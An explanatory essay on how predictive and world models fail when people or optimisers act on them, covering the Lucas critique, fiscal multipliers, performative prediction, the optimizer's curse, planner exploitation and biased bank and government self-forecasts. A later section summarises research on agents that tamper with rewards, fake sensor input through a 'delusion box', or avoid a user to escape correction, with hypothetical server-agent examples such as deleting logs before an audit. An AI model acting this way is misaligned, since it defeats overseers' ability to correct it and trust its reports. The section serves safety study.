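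If people understood the policy in advance, they would expect 4 percent inflation from the start, and even the first year's gain would disappear. The government also can't rely on the 0.5 staying constant. In Lucas's model, the effect of a surprise is proportional to τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² is how much individual prices vary around the general price level and σ² is how unpredictable the general level is. If the two are equal, the fraction is a half. If erratic policy then makes σ² four times as large, the fraction falls to a fifth, because sellers attribute most price rises to inflation.

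The government could not have discovered the problem by checking the economist's equation against the old records, because the equation agrees with the true relation as long as people expect 2 percent. Lucas thought something similar had just happened. The models had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the worsening of the trade-off that followed. Many Keynesian economists thought high inflation and unemployment in the 1970s had other main causes.

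Lucas did think economists could forecast the response to a rule that the government announces and keeps, because the public and the economists then expect the same thing. He wrote that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

### Models built to survive a change of policy

Economists tried to solve the problem with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. A DSGE modeller estimates features of households and firms that should stay the same when policy changes, such as how willing households are to postpone spending. The modeller then works out what households and firms would do under the new policy, usually assuming that they understand it. In the example above, such a model would keep πᵉ in the equation and calculate it from the government's policy.

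Early DSGE models were too simple for practical forecasting. Central banks took them more seriously after Frank Smets and Raf Wouters built a larger one and fitted it to seven data series, including output, wages and interest rates. *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) tested this model on American growth and inflation from 1992 to 2006, giving it only the data available at each date. It forecast about as well as the Federal Reserve's staff and a purely statistical model, and often better. But all three had almost no ability to forecast beyond the current quarter.

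Edge and Gürkaynak do not count these poor forecasts heavily against the model. The economy was calm in those years, and a central bank that controls inflation well leaves little except random movement to predict. Even a correct model would forecast as badly as a wrong one in such a period. They argue that the model could still give reasonable answers about what a different policy would do. That is possible, but the calm years provide no evidence for it.

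The 2008 financial crisis was a harder test for the models, which adjusted to the recession more slowly than forecasts that relied on human judgement. In *Where modern macroeconomics went wrong*, Stiglitz (2018) argues that DSGE models rested on a mistaken account of how people behave, which ignored much of what economists had learned about psychology and imperfect information. He also says the models represented the financial sector too crudely to help predict a financial crisis or respond to one.

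Storm, one of the harshest critics of DSGE models, would send them to a "Museum of Implausible Economic Models". Their defenders Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt accept in *On DSGE Models* (2018) that DSGE modellers failed to predict the crisis, but point out that most other economists and policymakers failed too. According to Bruegel's *The DSGE Model Quarrel (Again)*, they also argue that modellers have since added financial frictions and differences between households, and that there is no credible complete alternative for analysing policy.

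The defenders have a point, because a model that leaves out expectations cannot represent the government's mistake in the Phillips curve example. But including expectations helps only if the modeller is right about how people form them. Hurtado, an economist at the Bank of Spain, examined how a standard DSGE model would have performed if economists had estimated it during the 1970s. Its supposedly fixed parameters would have shifted markedly, like those of an old Phillips curve.

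### How much the critique matters in practice

Economists can test whether a model's parameters shift when policy changes. *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) tested this on American data from 1966 to 1997, a period that includes the Federal Reserve's change of course under Paul Volcker in 1979. Simple equations that used only past values explained 81 percent of the variation in inflation and 90 percent of the variation in output around its normal level. The equations that included expectations explained essentially none. Some of the forward-looking models were also less stable across policy changes than the backward-looking ones, the opposite of what Lucas's argument suggests.

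This can happen even if Lucas is right in principle. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated an economy in which people look ahead, then changed the central bank's rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had changed its own. The coefficients of a backward-looking model fitted to the simulated data did depend on the rule, but changes of this size moved them too little to matter much.

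Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, reply that the usual tests are too weak to find the effect. Those tests assume that random disturbances are equally large before and after a policy change, but the American economy became much less volatile after the early 1980s. When Lubik and Surico allowed for this, they found that the coefficients had shifted, both in simulated data and in actual American data.

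So the old models may be good enough for small, familiar adjustments, but their predictions about large changes deserve much less trust. Even a model that has passed every test gives limited reassurance, because, as Estrella and Fuhrer note, stability under past policy changes doesn't guarantee stability under changes nobody has tried.

### The growth forecasts for European austerity

From 2010 many European governments cut spending and raised taxes to reduce their deficits, and growth then fell well short of the forecasts. The expected loss of output from these measures depends on the fiscal multiplier, the change in output for each pound of change in government spending or taxes. Reducing the deficit by 3 percent of yearly output lowers output by 1.5 percent if the multiplier is 0.5, and by 4.8 percent if it is 1.6.

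Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), looked for a mistaken multiplier in the pattern of forecast errors across European countries. They estimated

growth forecast error = α + β × planned deficit reduction + ε

The forecast error is actual growth minus forecast growth over two years, and ε is the part of that error the rest of the equation doesn't explain. A shock that hit every country equally would show up in α. If forecasters had used the right multiplier, growth should not have fallen further short of forecasts in countries with large planned cuts than in the others, and β should be close to zero.

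For 2010–11, β was about −1.1, meaning that each additional percentage point of planned cuts went with growth about 1.1 points below forecast. The IMF thought forecasters had assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, which would put the true multiplier at around 1.6. Heyer, in *A review of the recent literature on fiscal multipliers*, reports the IMF's full range as 0.9 to 1.7.

In 2015, Möhlmann and Suyker of CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, repeated the calculation with revised growth figures and added two more periods.

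| Period | β, Blanchard and Leigh | β, CPB update |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| 2010–11 | −1.10 | −1.31 |
| 2011–12 | −0.47 | −0.48 |
| 2012–13 | −0.36 | −0.50 |
| 2013–14 | | 0.09 |
| 2014–15 | | 0.04 |

Both estimates for 2011–12 are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. By 2013–14 the effect had disappeared, perhaps because the crisis was ending or because forecasters had learned from their mistake.

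*What did forecasters learn during the European sovereign debt crisis* (Górnicka, Kamps and colleagues, 2018) gives direct evidence that forecasters learned. It compares the European Commission's forecasts with and without the extra cuts the Commission recommended, and calculates from the difference the multiplier the Commission had used. This averaged about a quarter in 2009–11 and was close to zero in early 2010, when some economists expected cuts to raise growth by restoring confidence. In 2012–15 it was about two thirds. The Commission had therefore started well below the 0.5 that Blanchard and Leigh assumed as the initial multiplier. Górnicka and colleagues conclude that the cuts did more harm than the forecasters expected, but that the true multiplier stayed below 1.

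Gros, Liscai and Shamsfakhr (2022), in *Planned Fiscal Consolidation and Under-Estimated Multipliers*, criticize the regression itself. It uses the cuts governments planned, while growth depends on the cuts they made, and in the euro area the two were almost unrelated in the forecasts made in spring 2009. They break the forecast error into four parts:

error = (error in underlying growth) − μ × (actual − planned cuts) + (μ̂ − μ) × planned cuts + shock

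where μ is the true multiplier and μ̂ is the assumed one. Blanchard and Leigh's β equals μ̂ − μ only if planned cuts are unrelated to the other three parts. Gros and colleagues doubt this, because governments with ambitious plans are more likely to fall short of them. By their own equation, however, a country that cuts less than planned should grow faster than forecast. That would make the multiplier look too small, so this flaw alone cannot explain Blanchard and Leigh's high figure.

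They also raise the stronger objection that the regression assumes one multiplier for all countries, even though some had banks under severe stress while money was flowing into Germany. Using the Commission's forecasts, they find that forecasters underestimated the multiplier mainly in 2011, and their best estimate of the multiplier never exceeds 1.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes its own forecasts, explains its errors differently. In *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis*, it finds little evidence that underestimating the effect of cuts contributed much. Its forecasters repeatedly assumed that the euro crisis would ease, and growth was weaker than forecast in countries whose borrowing costs turned out higher than assumed. If those countries had also planned the largest cuts, Blanchard and Leigh's regression would count damage from the euro crisis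 as an effect of the cuts. The OECD also suggests that their result depends on including Greece.

The case for a multiplier well above 1 is therefore weak, but the Commission's early assumption of almost no effect was clearly too low. A multiplier estimated from ordinary years might also fail in a crisis, because more households and firms are then short of cash and have to cut their spending as soon as their income falls. This can happen even if their expectations about policy have not changed.

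### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can also change people's behaviour when someone acts on it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such cases, and they call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it concerns. For example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself false, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. If a traffic jam is predicted and enough drivers avoid the road as a result, the jam doesn't happen.

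In this theory, θ stands for the settings of the predictive model, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on its predictions. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the outcomes that it helps to bring about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have better predicted the outcomes in its own D(θ). Retraining a stable model on the results of its own use would leave it unchanged.

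Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the chance of heads is 60 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 60 percent therefore makes the true chance 62 percent. Retraining moves the forecast to 62 percent, which raises the chance to 62.4 percent. With further retraining, the forecast and the true chance converge at 62.5 percent, where the forecast is both stable and correct.

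The optimal forecast is 66.7 percent, but the coin then lands heads only 63.3 percent of the time, so the forecast is more than three points too high. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the accurate forecast's (0.2333 compared with 0.2344), because a more biased coin is easier to predict. A forecaster judged on squared error can therefore score better by making the outcome more predictable, even if the forecast describes it less accurately. In other cases, people want to prove a forecast wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of medical forecasts, which doctors use to prevent the illness they predict.

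Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function has a suitable shape and outcomes respond only weakly to changes in the model. Otherwise the forecasts may never settle. Even a stable model can be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk.

Suppose the bank predicts that 10 percent of a group will default, sets its interest rate accordingly, and 10 percent do. If it had predicted 4 percent and charged less, perhaps only 4 percent would have defaulted. Either forecast would have matched the bank's records. The bank could find out whether a lower rate reduces defaults only by offering it to some similar borrowers. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can actively shape outcomes and still make predictions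 that no practical test can distinguish from what really happens.

### When people, rivals or copies respond to an agent

An agent that forecasts and then acts is in the same position as the bank. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be restated as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Their theory also covers people who deliberately adapt to a model, such as loan applicants who learn what the bank looks for.

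Suppose the agent that looks after the server often needs replies from staff. Its records show that they answer 90 percent of messages marked "urgent" within an hour, and 40 percent of the rest. Its world model predicts that marking the next message urgent will bring a faster reply. That is probably right for one message. But if the agent marks every message urgent, staff will come to expect the label and stop paying attention to it, just as inflation lost its effect in the Phillips curve example once people expected it. A real emergency will then have to wait with everything else.

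The agent made this mistake by evaluating one message at a time. Following Lucas, it should compare rules by predicting what would happen if it marked every message of this kind urgent. It could also tell staff that it will use the label only when a backup is about to fail, and keep to that, which would make their response easier to predict. The theory of performative prediction covers only part of the problem, because it assumes that using the same model twice produces the same distribution of outcomes, whereas staff who have answered several false alarms will respond differently to the next one.

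Rivals have a stronger reason to respond. An agent that sets a shop's prices may have records of price cuts that attracted customers while a competitor's prices stayed the same. If the competitor matches the next cut, both shops may sell about as much as before at lower prices. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) distinguishes performative prediction, which assumes that responses change smoothly, from models based on what the people responding want. The second approach suits the shop better, since a competitor might ignore a 4 percent cut and match a 5 percent one.

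Copies of the agent can cause trouble without noticing one another. Suppose 600 companies use the same agent, and every copy finds that a shared network is quietest at 2 a.m. and predicts that its backup will run faster then. All 600 move their backups, and 2 a.m. becomes the busiest hour of the night. The copies read past traffic correctly but wrongly assumed that the other backups would stay where they were. If each copy instead chose one of six night hours at random, about 100 backups would run in each hour. A copy has to simulate all 600 following the same plan to see that choosing at random works better.

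## Why picking the best-scoring plan favours the model's errors

Suppose a modeller avoids all these mistakes and builds a world model whose overestimates and underestimates of plans cancel out on average. Its score for a plan chosen in advance is then unbiased, but its score for the top-ranked plan is too high on average, because a plan is more likely to rank first if the model has overrated it.

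### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In a simple example, an agent drafts ten plans, all truly worth 0 compared with doing nothing. The model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the scores fall between −1 and 1. The highest of the ten scores averages 1.54. If the agent carries out the top-scoring plan whenever its score is above zero, it will do nothing only about once in a thousand tries, when all ten errors are negative.

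| Plans compared | Average score of the best | Chance that the best scores above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 0.85 | 87.5 percent |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9 percent |
| 100 | 2.51 | almost 100 percent |

The result does not depend on the bell curve. Let c be the plan the agent chooses, b the plan that is truly best, V a plan's score and μ its true worth. Then

E[V(c)] ≥ E[V(b)] = μ(b) ≥ E[μ(c)]

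The first step holds because c had the highest score, the second because the model's score for any given plan is right on average, and the third because no plan is worth more than b. The winner's score is therefore too high on average whenever errors sometimes determine which plan wins.

The effect is weaker when the plans differ a lot in true value, because the best one then usually scores highest. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three plans whose true values were 1 apart. The best plan scored highest 73 percent of the time, and the chosen plan's score exceeded its true value by 0.54 on average. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives this figure in place of the 0.22 they first published, which came from an error in their simulation.

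Suppose that true worth also varies from plan to plan, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, and the best of ten averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. Half of the variance in scores comes from true worth and half from error, so the winner's true worth averages half its score, or 1.09. With 100 plans, the winner's score averages 3.55 and its true worth 1.77. Searching through more plans finds a better one, but the amount by which its score overstates its worth grows just as fast.

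Choosing the top-scoring plan is still the best choice among these ten, but comparing its score with the baseline of doing nothing can mislead the agent. If the average plan is worth 1.5 less than doing nothing, the top-scoring plan will score 0.68 on average and usually pass, although it is worth −0.41 on average. The agent then approves harmful plans even though its simulator is unbiased.

### Shrinking the score

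The standard correction moves each score towards the average for plans of its kind:

corrected score = m + k × (V − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of such plans' true worth, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's errors. Lucas's sellers use the same fraction k to decide how much of a price rise is specific to their own product. In the example, k is a half, and a score of 0.68 becomes −1.5 + 0.5 × 2.18 = −0.41, so the agent would correctly do nothing.

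The correction can also change which plan ranks first if the model scores some plans more accurately than others. Suppose m is 0 and τ is 1. A familiar plan scores 2 with a typical error of 0.5, so k is 0.8 and the corrected score is 1.6. An unfamiliar plan scores 3 with a typical error of 2, so k is 0.2 and the corrected score is 0.6.

To apply the formula, an agent must know what similar plans were actually worth and how large the errors in past forecasts were. If those figures are right, it does not need to know how many plans it compared. But if it wrongly assumes the average plan is as good as doing nothing, it will correct 0.68 to 0.34 and still approve the harmful plan. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) describe meeting this difficulty in online experiments at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They warn that such corrections are sensitive to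 the assumed distribution of true effects, and arguably more so after selection.

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* goes further, arguing that these corrections are often unrealistic when people poorly understand the uncertainty. That objection is fair for a kind of plan nobody has tried, but leaving the score uncorrected amounts to setting σ to zero, which is harder to defend than a rough guess. An agent that only has to pick one of several plans can sometimes do without exact figures, since correcting the scores doesn't change their ranking when the errors are equal. But as *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out, people also need to know how large an effect is to justify going ahead.

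### How a planner finds the errors in a learned model

Many AI systems learn a world model from recorded experience and then use it to search for good sequences of actions. One common planner tries 300 sequences, keeps the 30 that score best, generates 300 more like them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The model's errors on these sequences are not independent, because similar plans tend to share the same error. A planner that finds one overrated plan therefore moves towards others like it.

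*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the use of the word "exploit" for this problem back to 1996. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned simulation and saw it take advantage of the simulation's errors. Recent experiments have measured how much damage such exploitation does.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) carried out the planner's current plan after every round of the search, instead of only at the end. In one task, the agent had to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. The plans solved 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after the usual 30, and 28 percent after 60, even though the model predicted that later plans would bring the agent closer to the goal.

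Faulty data caused most of these failures. The recorded positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it moved in the images, so the model underestimated the effect of each action and the planner chose actions that were too large. The model still passed the usual accuracy test. In one case it predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

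Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between two plans' predicted scores was real. On average, it was 85 percent in round 10 and 44 percent in round 20. This share corresponds to k in the correction above, so a correction calculated in round 10 would be much too weak in round 20. The share probably falls because the remaining plans become more alike in true worth while the model's errors stay large.

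The effect was common but not universal. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven ended up failing between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved in some earlier round. The other six failed at most 8 percent. The model's predictions were little help in detecting these failures. In the two-room task, the predicted score distinguished failing plans from working ones barely better than chance, because the search had selected all of them for their high predicted scores.

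In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) found the same problem in a game where two teams of five heroes fight. Kieto trained a policy (a rule for choosing actions) inside a learned simulator for 1,400 steps at a time. With further training, the policy's results in the real game repeatedly collapsed within a few updates, and no measurement inside the simulator tracked the collapse. The policy was learning to stop fighting because the simulator gave too much credit for playing safe.

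Checking the simulator against the games it had learned from would not have revealed the fault, because it predicted the right number of fallen towers in those games. In the policy's own games, the simulator predicted 1.79 times the true number, which made the policy look better than it was.

Models of robots also often overestimate success. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found one that predicted a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grip had missed. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports similar false predictions of success after failed grasps. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two world models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. *GroundedDream* suggests that a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can still overestimate the success of behaviour that departs from them.

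Some failures come from the planner rather than the model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) kept the models the same and changed how the planner sampled actions, which raised success in all nine settings it tested. The planner explains the two-room failures less well. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare a failed final plan with an earlier one that worked, the model had given the failed plan the better score, so the planner was working as designed when it chose that plan.

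### Why a nearly perfect model is not enough

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a mathematical reason to expect such failures. The paper defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the first is actually worse. It proves that, if an agent can vary its behaviour in arbitrarily small steps, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies have the same value. The proof covers worlds with a finite number of situations and actions. It shows that a misranked pair of policies exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the mistake will be serious.

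A second result limits how large the mistake can be. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong outcomes for any action in any situation. Let ε be the tolerated size of a misranking, so that the model and reality never prefer opposite policies by more than ε each. The longest horizon at which this is guaranteed is

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

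If δ is 1 percent and ε is 1, H is 11 steps. An H of 100 steps would require δ to be about 0.01 percent, so looking nine times as far ahead requires a model almost a hundred times as accurate. The formula depends on the model's worst error anywhere, which nobody knows for a model learned from data. It is therefore more useful for seeing how quickly the risk grows than for certifying a particular agent.

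### What the remedies cost

The formula supports the usual advice to keep simulations short, but short simulations miss delayed harm. When the agent simulated only one year ahead, deleting the server logs seemed harmless because the audit came in the second year.

Tian and colleagues compared several other remedies on the two-room task.

| Change | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 39 percent |
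| Keep each action within the range seen in training | 52 percent |
| Stop the search at its best round | 56 percent |
| Penalise plans on which five models disagree | 61 percent |
| Check that the predicted movements match the planned actions | 76 percent |
| Retrain the model on corrected data | 82 to 85 percent |

Limiting the actions lowered success on two other tasks, and the planner can still combine ordinary actions in a way the model mispredicts. Stopping early requires real trials to find out when to stop. The group of models, called an ensemble, uses disagreement between the models' predictions as a sign that they are unreliable, so it can miss a mistake that all the models make because they were trained on the same faulty records.

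For the matching check, a small network estimates the movement between two successive predicted situations. The planner lowers a plan's score if its actions do not add up to that movement. The check added at most about 3 percent to planning time in the two main tests. It is a poor default because it brought no significant gain where the planner was already sound. On one task, the planner solved every problem without the check and 92 percent with it.

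A broader remedy is pessimism, in which the agent lowers the score of any plan that leads to situations where the model has little data. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, notes that this gives up any improvement that lies outside the model's data. For example, a pessimistic agent that had deleted logs many times but never archived any might reject the £60 archive and keep deleting.

Repairing the model avoids that sacrifice. Kieto kept retraining the simulator on the policy's newest real games, which cut its overprediction of fallen towers from 79 to 16 percent. In a controlled comparison, policies trained in the repaired simulator won 58 percent of real games, against 49 percent for those trained in the old one. Kieto also kept the policy close to the version that had done best in real games, and the final policy won 70 percent when playing the side the game favours. Long simulations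 can therefore work, but Kieto's system also played about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose which version of the policy to keep and the rest to retrain the simulator. Sommer and Schilling retrained their models on failed attempts too, which raised success from 93 to 95 percent with one model and from 85 to 93 percent with another. They say this reduced the exploitation but did not end it. Retraining on failures is also harder for an agent that manages a company's only server, because it cannot collect thousands of them.

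People can sometimes spot a bad simulation without running real trials. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking them which of two simulated sequences is more realistic. The wording matters because someone asked which sequence does the task better might choose one that reaches the goal by passing through a wall. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 such comparisons raised the model's accuracy from 88 to 97 percent. Training a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match 1,000 real observations, even when a program that knew the true rules replaced the human judges. The method also relies on errors that are easy to see, such as passing through a wall. Few people could tell that a simulation was wrong to put the risk of an audit at 2 percent instead of 10.

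### When the agent can alter the simulator

In all these cases the planner uses the model without changing it. An agent with more control over its surroundings might change the simulator, the scoring rule or their inputs.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied this possibility with an imaginary device they call a delusion box, which the agent can program to replace whatever its sensors report. They considered four idealised agents and gave arguments, but not full proofs, about what each would do.

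An agent that maximises reward will set the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P, and not using it is worth less than 1 − P(1 − r), so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 67 percent if r is 0.5.

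An agent whose goal is defined by its observations will make the box show that the goal has been reached. An agent that wants to predict its observations will make the box produce predictable ones, much as the forecaster in the coin example gained by making the coin more biased. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason not to use the box constantly, because the box hides the world the agent wants to learn about.

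Few people want an agent that seeks only knowledge. As an alternative, Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes scoring the state of the world as the agent's model represents it, rather than the raw observations. The server agent would then gain nothing by changing the file that reports free disk space, because its model would still represent the disk as full.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) worked out which designs give an agent a motive to tamper with the scoring rule or its inputs. They say an agent has this motive if it can tamper and doing so would increase its reward. To test a design, they draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the agent's action, through the scoring rule or its inputs, to the reward. If there is no such path, there is no motive, but a path shows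 only that a motive is possible.

| How the agent scores a plan | Motive to tamper |
|---|---|
| By the reward it expects to receive | It may gain by changing the scoring rule or faking the inputs |
| By today's scoring rule, allowing for how a new rule would change its later actions | Only to protect today's rule, even from correction |
| By today's scoring rule, ignoring any later change to the rule | None to change or protect the rule |
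| By what it believes the user wants, learning from the user's feedback | Only to make the feedback more informative |
| By its present world model's picture of the world, ignoring later changes to that model | None to change the world model |

They illustrate the first three with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the scoring rule wrongly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects the rule. An agent that maximises the reward it receives changes the rule to reward both, and collects both. An agent that takes later changes to the rule into account avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores later changes neither avoids the user nor touches the rule, so the user corrects the rule and the agent collects diamonds.

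These conclusions depend on assumptions that can fail. One is that the scoring rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the rule, the agent may want to change the rule to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that wants more informative feedback might also get it by unacceptable means, such as interrogating the user by force.

An agent with no motive to tamper can still have a wrong scoring rule or world model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that this design needs an accurate model, and gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself. A server agent built this way would have no reason to fake the disk reading, but it could still delete the only copy of the access logs if its model classified them as temporary files.

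## What happens when the modeller gains from the result

The errors in the last section can arise even if nobody cares which plan wins, but often somebody does. A bank that estimates its loans are safe may need less of its owners' money, and a government that forecasts fast growth can put off spending cuts. These are self-run evaluations, in which the party that proposes an action also evaluates it. Researchers have compared many such evaluations with what happened later.

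### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is the money its owners have put in, plus the profits they have left there. Losses on loans reduce it first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. Regulators set a minimum, and owners usually prefer to stay close to it because the bank can then lend more with the same capital.

Older international rules sorted loans into broad categories and set a flat capital requirement for each, so a bank could have to hold as much capital against a loan to a sound company as against a loan to a risky one. From 2007, the Basel II rules let banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement.

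For a €1 million company loan on standard terms, the formula requires about €73,900 of capital if the estimated probability of default is 1 percent and €55,700 if it is 0.5 percent, a difference of about €18,200. Lowering the estimate from 3 to 2.5 percent frees only about €5,000, so a bank gains most by underestimating the risk of its safer borrowers.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used German records of individual loans to test whether banks did this. German supervisors had to approve each model, and they approved a bank's loan portfolios one at a time. A company could therefore have loans from two large banks in the same year, when one bank's estimate determined how much capital that bank had to hold and the other's had no effect because its portfolio was awaiting approval. Both banks were estimating the same thing, but the estimates that affected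 capital were 22 to 29 percent lower. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

The economy and the company's condition were the same for both banks, so neither can explain that gap. But supervisors often waited for more data before approving a portfolio, so approved portfolios might have differed from the others in some other way. Behn and colleagues therefore also looked within the approved portfolios. Banks underestimated defaults most for the safest borrowers, where underestimating lowers the capital requirement under the formula most. Estimates for the same company were lower at banks that were short of capital and at banks where lending was a larger part of the business.

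The banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests they knew of risks their official figures left out. An earlier version of the study found that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. Some of that shortfall may be due to a recession during the period, but a recession would not explain why two banks gave different estimates for the same company.

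The bias seems to have come in with the estimates for new loans, not through banks lowering old ones. When an existing borrower's loan moved to the new system, the estimate stayed about the same. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform underpredicted defaults by 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 and 1 point more in 2010 than estimates for loans made in the year before it. A reviewer looking for altered figures would therefore have missed the bias.

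American studies found a similar pattern. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) examined loans that several banks make jointly, with each bank reporting its own estimate of the risk. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower. Across a whole portfolio, the difference was as large as 1 percentage point, enough to improve the portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third.

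Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, studied banks' forecasts of their trading losses. A bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. In the quarter after a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure more often. Volatile markets could also explain this pattern, because capital often falls in them and they cause honest errors. The study therefore used a threshold in the penalty rules where the gain from underreporting changes abruptly, and the results supported the link with incentives. Anyone can check a trading forecast the next day, but this quick feedback did not by itself prevent the bias.

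### Governments that forecast their own budgets

A government that must keep its projected deficit below a limit can cut spending, raise taxes, or forecast higher growth. Suppose the limit is 3 percent of yearly output, and the government expects growth of 1 percent and a deficit of 3.4 percent. If each extra point of growth reduces the deficit by half a point, forecasting growth of 2 percent lowers the projected deficit to 2.9 percent. The budget then complies with the rule without spending cuts or tax rises.

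Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average, governments overestimated growth by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 points two years ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. They overestimated their budget balances by 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5 percent of output at the same horizons. The bias was larger in booms, which governments tended to assume would last.

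Unexpected recessions could explain much of this average without any favouritism. They don't explain as well why the bias was larger in euro countries, whose governments were subject to a shared limit on deficits. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*, found that these governments were especially optimistic when their deficits were already above the 3 percent ceiling, forecasting a rapid improvement that did not come.

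Some of those governments may have sincerely planned cuts that their parliaments later refused. The rule still gave them a reason to believe their own plans. It was meant to restrain borrowing, but a government could meet it on paper by forecasting lower borrowing, so it also encouraged optimistic forecasts.

### A regulator's case for repealing its own rules

In February 2026 EPA repealed all its limits on greenhouse gas emissions from road vehicles. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) listed savings of over $1.3 trillion from 2027 through 2055 and no costs. About $1.1 trillion would come from cheaper new vehicles, and the other $200 billion from people no longer having to buy electric chargers and related equipment.

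The full analysis, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), does include costs, mainly for the extra fuel that less efficient vehicles burn. It presents four scenarios, shown here in billions of 2024 dollars.

| Fuel prices | Fuel costs counted | Savings, at 3 percent | Costs, at 3 percent | Net, at 3 percent | Net, at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard projection | Whole life of vehicle | 1,290 | 1,470 | −180 | +89 |
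| Low | Whole life of vehicle | 1,340 | 1,090 | +250 | +320 |
| Standard projection | First 2.5 years | 1,290 | 500 | +790 | +600 |
| Low | First 2.5 years | 1,340 | 420 | +920 | +680 |

The percentages in the headings are discount rates. In the first scenario, raising the rate from 3 to 7 percent turns a loss into a gain, because buyers save on the vehicle at once and pay for the fuel over many years.

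The savings hardly change between scenarios, so an announcement of savings alone leaves out what does change. The fact sheet also put the average saving at over $2,400 per vehicle, which matches the $2,420 in the scenarios with low fuel prices rather than the $2,330 in the standard projection. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, report that President Trump also announced the $1.3 trillion without mentioning the costs.

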